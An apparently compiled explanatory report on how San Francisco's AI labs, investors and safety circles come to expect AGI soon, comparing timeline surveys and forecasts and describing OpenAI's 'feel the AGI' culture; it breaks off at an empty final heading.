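# "Feel the AGI": how San Francisco's AI scene sustains belief in imminent AGI

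## The San Francisco AI scene and the belief in imminent AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Many of the people who build, fund or study AI in and around San Francisco expect it within a few years. They work for frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), start-ups, investment firms or research nonprofits, and their social circles overlap enough to count as a single scene. One explanation for their belief is that they see the technology earlier and use it more than almost anyone. Another is that they spend time with people who share the belief. Comparing these explanations requires defining some terms first, because people use "AGI" to mean several different events.

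### What a date for AGI means

A person's timelines are their estimate of when AGI, or some similar milestone, will arrive. Careful forecasters state them as probabilities over years, as the essayist Scott Alexander does in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) describes a large survey of AI researchers in which each respondent likewise gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a curve to each respondent's answer, then combined the curves.

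A single forecast year leaves out most of the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI was as likely as not, were somewhat later, and in November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings. The median is later than the most likely year because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take many decades, which gives the distribution a long tail of later dates.

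Someone has short timelines if they think AGI will more likely than not arrive within about five years. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, does not have short timelines by this definition, because as of late 2026 the year by which he gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving is eight years away. He still gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027.

The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled published AI researchers since 2016, and its latest round drew on 1,580 answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that respondents saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but of every occupation being automated only by 2098. The previous round, the subject of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had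 2,778 respondents. The corresponding dates were 2047 and 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The difference in definitions probably does not explain the whole 56-year gap. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to take over every occupation soon after. The researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the gap is so large, and suggest that the wording of the questions may contribute along with the definitions. Still, people can make AGI sound close by quoting the survey's first date, or remote by quoting its second.

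In his forecast, Alexander makes a related distinction between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that *does* half of them. He expects a "diffusion gap" between the two, with even odds that it lasts less than ten years. Other people in these arguments are predicting different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in his AI newsletter, lists six, including the first system with some particular capability, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. He thinks people now most often mean some form of superintelligence, or AI that does roughly everything better than people do.

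### Who makes up the scene

The labs' technical staff are central to the scene because very few people know how to build a frontier model. The journalist Jasmine Sun interviews them at length and off the record, and in June 2026 she described the results to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi. Sun asks her subjects what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all of them have had none. Most of the people she knows in the industry, whether libertarian or left-leaning, expect mass job losses within a few years. Her subjects are friends, acquaintances and strangers, so this is a well-placed reporter's impression rather than a survey. Their reasons for continuing to work on AI varied more than their expectations. Some were optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, some thought the technology would come whatever they did, and some wanted to be in a secure position when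 it came.

Founders and investors are a more mixed group, and a founder can succeed with today's models without holding any view about AGI. At San Francisco Tech Week in October 2026, Ruwitch (2026), in *What are they saying about AI at San Francisco Tech Week?*, met people with an app for finding street food, an app for finding good motorcycle roads and a tool for performance reviews. They talked of a gold rush, and their worries were often about a bubble and what happens if funding runs out.

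Other circles formed around the dangers of AI. The Rationalists are a community that grew out of online forums such as LessWrong. Its members try to reason more clearly, and many of them were early to fear that AI could escape human control. Effective altruists try to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and some of them concluded that reducing AI risk is among the top priorities. Outsiders tend to treat the two groups as one. A memo that circulated in the White House in 2026 accused effective altruism of having built an "AI-doom pipeline." Noah Smith, an economics writer who has spent much of the last 25 years around Bay Area tech people, replies in Noahpinion that the memo mistakes the Rationalists for effective altruists.

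People who work on AI risk professionally know each other. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Her husband, Paul Christiano, sits on OpenAI's board. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR takes no money from the labs, partly to guard against such pressures.

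Accelerationists want AI progress to go faster. According to Sun, they argue that technological advance has historically been the only reliable source of growth and prosperity, and that people who would slow it down because of an apocalypse scenario would also have blocked the Industrial Revolution. Their favorite insult is therefore "doomer", for anyone who thinks advanced AI may well be catastrophic. The start-up Mechanize, which advertises the automation of all human labor, is part of the same scene.

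The Los Angeles Times' *At the epicenter of AI* (2026) reports that, beyond the AI scene, Bay Area residents are as conflicted about AI as the rest of the country. The week OpenAI demonstrated its new assistants in San Francisco, an 81-year-old at a community tech event thirteen miles away in Oakland wanted help removing Google's chatbot from her devices.

### From the Extropians to ChatGPT

The Rationalists, the oldest strand of the scene, predate all of the labs. Smith traces them back to the Extropians, a group of futurists in the 1990s who looked to technology to lift the limits on human life and intelligence. Such ideas were marginal in the local tech culture then and for long afterwards. The industry's money and offices were on the Peninsula to the south, and programmers who chose San Francisco in the 2000s were often rebelling against that world. They hoped above all that the internet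 would break the control of information and, with it, the old hierarchies. Smith remembers the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as the touchstone of the time, rather than LessWrong.

Effective altruists took up AI safety later, when the basic ideas were, by Smith's account, already in place. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, and a group of its former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Smith dates the city's "AI Era" from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT and turned a niche concern into a citywide one. His history is a memoir, written from what he calls a quasi-outsider's perspective, but the order of events matters for explaining the belief. Some people in the scene were thinking about superhuman AI long before there was a language model to point to, so they cannot have got the idea from today's models. The same cannot be said of the thousands who arrived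 after 2022, when they could already see working models.

### When it comes and whether it will be good

People who disagree bitterly about whether AGI will be good often agree about when it will come. Late in 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that he strongly believed a good future was possible if the industry changed course. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* sets his post beside the response of Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, who called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Ansari did not dispute Wang's timing and took it as the reason to act.

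The same thing happens on a smaller scale. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* describes a picnic that autumn in a park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, attended by a couple of dozen people from start-ups, large tech companies, nonprofits and protest groups. One guest thought safety was an engineering problem. Another, who had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, strongly disagreed and wanted a complete stop. Everyone the reporter spoke to felt the urgency. At the extreme, Sun met a conference guest who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be running the world after AGI. She does not think this view is common in the labs.

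Accelerationists and doomers are less sharply divided than their insults suggest. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later proposed a temporary joint pause by the United States and China. Accelerationists attacked the plan, but Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* points out that it also projects unprecedented economic growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," said Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project.

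People who expect AGI later can also fear it. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey, whose 50% date was 2042, gave a median 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. So a person's fear is a poor guide to their timelines. Short timelines can still be frightening in themselves, because they leave less time to prepare. Mowshowitz writes that he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027.

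### Social reinforcement and the genetic fallacy

Social reinforcement is the claim that status, belonging and repetition can make people believe something more strongly, or keep believing it longer, than they would with the same evidence in different company. Suppose an engineer has studied the test results and thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. She moves into a house where everyone says 2028, and her housemates receive her opinions better once she says it too. A year later, reinforcement has raised her estimate for 2030 to 80%, though she has learned nothing new about the models. If a much-awaited model then disappoints and she stays at 80% because her housemates all have an excuse for it, reinforcement is protecting her belief.

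This is a kind of social influence, in which people change what they believe, or what they say they believe, because of those around them. In selection, by contrast, people who already hold a belief join a group, or those who don't hold it leave, so the group can become unanimous without any member changing their mind. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff, against 39% of US adults, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These percentages don't show why the two groups differ. Influence could produce the gap, but so could selection, if people who expect a great deal of AI are the ones who apply to Anthropic, or evidence, since the staff work with the models every day.

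Even if someone proved that the San Francisco AI scene reinforces belief in imminent AGI, it would still be an open question when AGI will arrive. Concluding that a belief is false because of how people came to hold it is the genetic fallacy. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer learned it from others and would get odd looks for denying it, but smoking does cause cancer. Similarly, an engineer who got her 2028 forecast from her housemates may turn out to be right.

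Doubt has social origins too. Sun says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. She attributes this to the press's bad experience with cryptocurrency. A reporter who picks up skepticism in such a newsroom could still be right, as could the engineer who picked up her belief in imminent AGI from her housemates.

The origins of the belief do matter for how much weight an outsider should give to agreement. If a hundred researchers independently arrive at 2028, their agreement is substantial evidence for someone who cannot judge the technology, but it counts for about as much as one opinion if ninety-nine of them took the date from the hundredth. Proof of reinforcement would therefore be a reason to stop relying on the scene's consensus and return to the other evidence, whichever conclusion it supports.

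### The mood in late 2026

By November 2026 the mood in the scene had turned to alarm. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said "long timelines aren't what they used to be" at the Curve, a conference in Berkeley earlier that autumn. On November 5 METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI. Within days, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) moved his forecast from "at least the better part of a decade" to superintelligence by 2030. Kokotajlo said he was "scared, sad, and angry". In the city, robots fought in a former mattress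 showroom and billboards read "stop hiring humans", part of what *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles* (Oreskovic, 2026) calls the "cartoonish futurism" of daily life there.

Many people were not persuaded. Anthropic had redacted the most important data in METR's report, and OpenAI, on a similar measure, found only a small speed-up in its own progress, as Mother Jones noted. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than the famous forecasts imply, though he calls the forecasters honest and smart. Mowshowitz thought the shift toward earlier dates was correct but overdue. The labs had been describing their own acceleration for months, and he said people who changed their minds only after METR's report "should have made a lot of these updates months ago". Perhaps they were sensibly waiting for a check from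 outside the companies. They may also have been waiting for people they respect to change their minds first, and an observer can't easily tell these motives apart.

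## What surveys show about AGI dates at frontier labs and elsewhere

If people in the San Francisco scene expected AGI at about the same time as everyone else who follows AI, social reinforcement would have little to explain. It is hard to tell whether they do, because no published survey appears to have asked a large random sample of lab staff when they expect AGI. The evidence consists of a small set of interviews, forecasts from panels on which lab staff are a minority, and dates from groups that include few of them. It points to a real gap between the scene and others who follow AI, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question asked.

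### Interviews with lab researchers and academics

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between labs and universities. It draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 AI researchers invited. Seven worked at a frontier lab (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI) and four used to. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors; three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

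The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research and whether an "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which AI builds better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. They did not ask when AGI would arrive, but the answers bear on that question. People who expect this feedback loop have more reason than those who doubt it to expect AGI soon after AI becomes a competent researcher.

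Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvement. The academics varied more in their answers, and several thought major obstacles remained that would require new ideas. Former lab researchers were divided, while people from nonprofits and the rest of industry mostly pointed to major obstacles. Academics were also more skeptical that progress would become explosive.

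The groups' views overlapped, though. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher thought the change would be gradual and was already happening. Sixteen of the 25 interviewees expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth, so at least seven of the doubters were not academics. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

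Labs and academia differed more sharply in what people felt able to talk about. Every lab researcher said that self-improving AI was regularly discussed at work, and one said that leaders encouraged these discussions even among staff who were not "believers in AGI". A PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants attributed the divide to several factors, including firsthand experience of progress, commercial incentives and the tendency of believers to join labs.

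The comparison is between groups of seven and nine people, so one person changing their mind would noticeably alter it. The study is also limited by its recruitment. Ten of the 25 participants came through the researchers' professional contacts or through snowball sampling, in which participants recommend others. Snowball samples tend to include many people who know each other. Field and colleagues tried to counter this by asking for people who might disagree, but many of their contacts came from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

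The interviewers found the other 15 participants through papers and conference workshops, many of them on self-improving AI or AI for research, so academics who never think about these topics were unlikely to be invited. If most academics are like that, as one of the PhD students suspected, the gap between labs and universities as a whole may be wider than it appears from the interviews.

The analysis could also have introduced errors. The first author devised the categories alone, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the interviews the same way. For the charts that compare views by affiliation, the researchers had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify each person's position from an anonymized transcript. Their example prompt included the type of organization the person worked for. If Claude used that information to classify ambiguous transcripts, rating lab researchers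 as confident and academics as doubtful, the charts would exaggerate the divide. There is no sign that this happened, but hiding the affiliations would have ruled it out.

The interviews are also more than a year old. Seventeen participants described a progression in which AI would first become very good at coding and later take over research. Much of the first step has since happened, at least by the companies' own figures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged, and that OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labor. Nobody has re-interviewed the nine academics to find out whether this changed their minds.

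### Five groups forecast 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, which collected probabilities from several groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. The researchers also recruited 38 superforecasters, people with a verified record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

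To recruit people from AI companies, the team picked research and engineering staff at random from organizations behind leading models and from highly funded AI start-ups. Few of those invited took part, so the final group was not a random sample. The team contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and 147 of them, or about 3%, completed the survey. It took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. People willing to spend a working day on forecasts may differ from their colleagues in ways the results don't show.

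Each participant divided 100% between three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
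- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and compresses years of research into months or days.

The rapid scenario is the closest to AGI but is more demanding because it includes robots that can work in any home or factory. Economists gave it an average probability of 14.0%, against 47.4% for moderate progress and 38.6% for slow. Superforecasters gave 12.6% to rapid progress and 45.0% to slow, which leaves about 42% for moderate. The public gave 18.1% to rapid, 41.0% to moderate and 40.8% to slow.

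Karger and colleagues mostly group the AI company staff with the policy researchers as "AI experts". Like every other group, these experts thought the rapid scenario was the least likely of the three. The table shows the range of the middle half of each group's answers, rounded to whole percentages.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 17–60% | 32–65% | 7–20% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 17–60% | 30–60% | 5–20% |
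| Superforecasters | 30–66% | 30–55% | 5–15% |
| General public | 20–60% | 30–55% | 5–25% |

Among the AI experts, a quarter gave the slow scenario 17% or less and another quarter gave it 60% or more, a gap of more than 40 percentage points. The average economist and the average superforecaster were only about six points apart on the same question. The researchers report that differences between groups are small relative to disagreement within them. Knowing whether someone works in AI or economics therefore helps very little in guessing their forecast for 2030.

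The groups disagreed more about what powerful AI would do. In the rapid scenario, the median AI expert expected the US economy to be growing by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, while the median economist expected 3.5%. The researchers found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about the economic effects of capable AI, and less from different beliefs about how soon it will be built. So an economist who dismisses the idea of an AI-driven economic boom may still expect much the same technology by 2030 as an engineer who believes in one.

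This seems to conflict with the interviews, in which the labs and the universities seemed far apart. The reason may partly be that very few of the "AI experts" work at a frontier lab. Almost half of them are policy researchers, and the rest include start-up employees. If lab staff gave much higher probabilities to rapid progress than everyone else, the combined figures would partly hide the difference.

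The questions also differ. The interviews were about whether AI research will automate and accelerate itself, and other forecasters disagree more about this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for a world in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Much of the disagreement about acceleration may therefore be about whether AI will get that good at research.

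It is also possible that the gap between labs and universities is modest and that a sample of only 25 interviews made it look larger. The interviewees included a confident professor and a lab researcher who expected gradual change, which is consistent with opinion varying widely within both groups and the averages differing only somewhat.

### The dispute over the scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of Karger's co-authors work, had already used almost the same three scenarios on its own panel, which caused an argument. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, which answers regular surveys about AI. Its experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff from frontier companies.

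In November 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario describes a great deal of progress, so someone who expects AI to stagnate has no scenario to choose. The writer also worried about anchoring, since respondents who see half-automated freelance programming labeled "slow" may infer that sensible people expect at least that much.

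A co-author of the report replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. The co-author added that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This reply addresses the missing option but not anchoring, which can affect sophisticated respondents too.

The post's second complaint was that the institute had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. These quantities can differ widely. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. The institute accepted this point and changed its report. The report had first given a 23% chance of rapid progress, and now gives a prediction that 23% of panelists would say the rapid scenario fits best.

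Karger and colleagues collected probabilities, so the second complaint is weaker against their numbers, but the first still applies. Anchoring would probably push every group in the same direction, which makes the absolute percentages less trustworthy than the comparison between groups. The lack of an option below "slow" could distort that comparison too. A skeptic who expects almost no progress and a moderate who expects a very good assistant would both put most of their probability on "slow", so the data would not show the difference between them.

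### Dates for AGI in other surveys

Some surveys ask for a year instead of using scenarios. The nearest thing to a survey of the scene's safety wing is a poll of the leaders and researchers at an invitation-only summit on existential risk, run by its organizers in February 2026. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to have their answers published. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. For the poll, AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. Several respondents said their dates would be earlier for computer-based work alone, in one case by one to three years.

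Critics pointed out that the guests were not a neutral sample. The organizers had invited people who work on catastrophic risks, and people who think AGI is a century away are less likely to choose that work. Even so, only 22% of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Most of the others expected it in the early or mid-2030s, which is soon by historical standards but just outside the five-year limit for short timelines.

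AI researchers in general gave later dates, such as 2042 in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. The team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. That is a much broader sample than a summit or a set of interviews provides, but Portfolio reports that the team thinks it probably under-represents frontier-lab researchers, because their companies publish less and less at such venues. The answers were more than 18 months old when the results came out in September 2026.

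In the same survey series, which covers the wider field, the 50% date was 2061 in 2016 and still 2059 in 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all of its questions were identical to those in earlier rounds, so new wording cannot account for most of the drop up to 2023. The date for full automation of labor also fell, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

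The largest change in the first date came between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT. Thousands of researchers, most of them presumably outside San Francisco's AI scene, revised their expectations in the same direction as the scene. Their expectations may have shifted further since, so comparing the summit's 2033 with their 2042 probably overstates the current gap. It is unclear by how much, because the dates also rest on different definitions.

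A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gave later dates. LEAP panelists answered its questions between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The institute set a high bar for AGI, requiring a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and to run at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

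The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. People often quote the 2050 figure without the assumption. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so an expert with these views would put the 50% date for AGI some years after 2050.

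The scenario objection does not affect these dates, because panelists named a year instead of choosing among descriptions. The question depends on what a future panel will agree about, but a majority will either agree or not, so the 80% is an ordinary probability. Experts and summit guests do seem to disagree, since their definitions don't obviously explain a gap of almost two decades. The LEAP definition requires the AI to beat very good professionals, which should make the experts' dates later, but the summit's definition includes physical work, which should make the guests' dates later.

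Superforecasters on the panel also put the chance before 2100 at 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047. A few months before, superforecasters had been the group least inclined to expect rapid progress in Karger's survey. The panel's superforecasters also gave an earlier date than the experts for when an AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert said 2030, and the public said 2037. The order of the groups therefore depends on the question, and perhaps on when it is asked.

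### Early dates outside the labs

Some people with no obvious stake in the San Francisco scene expect AGI just as soon. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Together, these groups make up 66% of those polled. Only 3.9% thought AGI was impossible.

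The definition helps explain such early dates. Cybernews counted a system as AGI if it could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. A respondent could reasonably think that today's best models pass this test and still agree with the LEAP experts about LEAP's test. The poll was also conducted online with only 103 people, so it can't settle what AI researchers think.

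The same poll shows that researchers can expect AGI soon without trusting today's methods to produce it. A majority, 52.4%, thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods would be enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Since 66% placed AGI within five years or in the present, at least 18% must have given that answer and also said a breakthrough was needed. Some of these researchers presumably expect the breakthrough to come soon. For this group, doubts about current methods were not evidence of long timelines, although people sometimes cite them that way.

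Early dates also seem common among national security professionals. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili reports that most respondents expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. Their careers and colleagues are quite unlike a lab engineer's, but they may have taken their dates from the labs' public statements, in which case their agreement with the labs adds little independent evidence.

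The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) acknowledges the support and partnership of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Officials who already worried about AI may have been more willing to take part in a project called the AI Risk Barometer.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to core ideas in AI safety. His survey was about the dangers of AI rather than AGI dates, but it suggests that differences between safety researchers and other AI experts may not always reflect different judgments of the same arguments, since many of the other experts may never have encountered those arguments.

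### Lab staff and location

The gap between the AGI dates given by lab staff and those given by comparable people elsewhere matters most for the scene, but it remains the least well measured. The interviews included seven current lab researchers. Karger's survey had at most 27, and LEAP's headline figures combine lab researchers with economists and policy specialists. Sacher and colleagues' figure covers only Anthropic's staff and concerns a Nobel-level discovery, which may well come before AGI.

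Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 of them by the autumn of 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and that those with something to say were most likely to agree. Members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade acknowledges these biases, which mean the interviews can show that some lab staff hold certain views but not how many.

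A proper survey would pick employees at random from several labs, promise them anonymity, and ask for the probability of a precisely defined milestone by several dates. It would ask the same question of researchers of similar age and skill who work elsewhere. A few hundred answers from each group would be enough to estimate the difference between their forecasts. The labs' secrecy makes it hard to get a list of employees to sample from, and employees may hesitate to give an outsider a forecast that bears on their company's value.

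The surveys have even less data on location. Karger and colleagues took the unusual step of recording which continent their economists lived on and adjusting the results because too many Europeans had replied, but a continent is far too coarse a unit for studying San Francisco. The interviews offer only anecdotes. A professor from China said that people there regard an intelligence explosion as impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies care mostly about applications. Several participants with European perspectives were similarly skeptical, and one PhD student contrasted this with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset".

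None of these surveys compares people who work for the same company in different places, which would be the most useful comparison. Google DeepMind, for example, has researchers in both London and the Bay Area, with access to much the same models and a similar stake in the company's success. If those in California gave clearly earlier dates, and had not done so before moving there, inside knowledge would be hard to accept as the explanation. If both offices gave the same dates, that would suggest that working at a lab matters more than living among AI people in San Francisco.

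## "Feel the AGI": slogans and rituals inside the labs

Working at a frontier lab may make people expect AGI sooner, possibly because they use the newest models every day or because of the company's culture. The best-known part of that culture is the slogan "feel the AGI", which OpenAI's staff picked up from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist until 2024. It means feeling in your gut, as well as accepting intellectually, that the company is close to building AGI.

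Sutskever had been right about neural networks early, so he had some grounds for trusting his gut, and his colleagues had some reason to listen to him. He was one of three people behind AlexNet, a 2012 program that experts often call the Big Bang of AI (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025, *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*).

### The speeches, the chant, the effigy and the bunker

The earliest stories about Sutskever are the best attested. Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI in 2017 and became its chief futurist, testified in May 2026 in the lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, Sutskever's fellow co-founder. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), Achiam said that in the early days Sutskever would get up on tables and give impassioned speeches, usually about the science-fiction-like future that was approaching. The speeches came years before ChatGPT, so it cannot have inspired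 them.

The story of the chant comes from anonymous sources. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported it in The Atlantic in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. They reported that "feel the AGI" was Sutskever's constant refrain and that he led staff in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party. Mind Matters later quoted a version in which he led chants "at team meetings", and Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* puts them "around the office". He may have led the chant in all these places, but the later versions suggest a regular practice, while the original article describes it at one party.

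The same Atlantic article, again citing unnamed people, reports that Sutskever commissioned a wooden effigy for a leadership retreat in 2023 and set it on fire. The figure represented an "unaligned" AI, meaning one that works against humanity's interests. This is the most theatrical of the stories and the least connected to timelines, because burning the effigy expressed a commitment to stop a dangerous AI, which someone could share without expecting AGI until 2060.

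Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) recounts that in the summer of 2023, Sutskever was explaining a plan to some new researchers and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". When one of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant, he replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He reasoned that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology, so its core scientists would need protection, though going into the bunker would be optional. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the passage at length from an adaptation in The Atlantic.

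The dialogue comes from one unnamed researcher who was in the room. Two other unnamed sources told Hao that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker, so it was probably not a one-off joke, though it could have been a running one. Hetzner and Ivanova attribute the remark to "people present at the time", which makes the evidence sound broader than it is. Neither OpenAI nor Sutskever answered their request for comment, sent outside normal hours.

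Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, told Hao that by the time of the remark Sutskever thought AGI was imminent. But in November 2025 Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that an AI able to learn as well as a person was perhaps five to 20 years away, and most of that range is too long to count as a short timeline. The slogan was in general use by then.

### AGI in OpenAI's company values

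OpenAI also made AGI part of its official values in the autumn of 2023. Its careers page had listed six values: audacious, thoughtful, unpretentious, impact-driven, collaborative and growth-oriented. The company replaced all of them sometime between September 25 and October 16, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from ‘thoughtful’ to ‘scrappy’*. "AGI focus" came first on the new list, followed by "intense and scrappy", "scale", "make something people love" and "team spirit". Semafor's *OpenAI quietly changed its core values* quotes the explanation under "AGI focus": "Anything that doesn't help with that is out of scope."

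AGI was already OpenAI's purpose. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. With the new list, the company asked each employee to share this purpose and told applicants they would have to care about it. The list gave no date for AGI, so an engineer who expected it in 2045 could have accepted "AGI focus" without pretending.

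Official wording is a weak guide to what employees believe, because executives change it when the business changes. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit. AGI has also become part of a job title. *The Rules Don't Apply. We're Not a Typical Company* (2026), Reformed Journal's review of Hao's book, identifies Fidji Simo as OpenAI's chief executive of AGI deployment.

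Almost all of this evidence concerns OpenAI, so Sutskever's behavior is not a basis for conclusions about other labs. The closest equivalent at Anthropic is a regular talk to the whole staff by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Employees call it the Dario Vision Quest, a name Amodei told Patel he had tried to resist. He said the talks cover models, products and the state of the industry, which sounds like an ordinary company meeting. No chant or bonfire at Anthropic or Google DeepMind has become public in the same way. That may be because those companies have none, or because neither has been exposed, as OpenAI was, by a boardroom revolt, a book based on about 90 insiders and a trial in which its staff testified.

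### How a ritual is supposed to work

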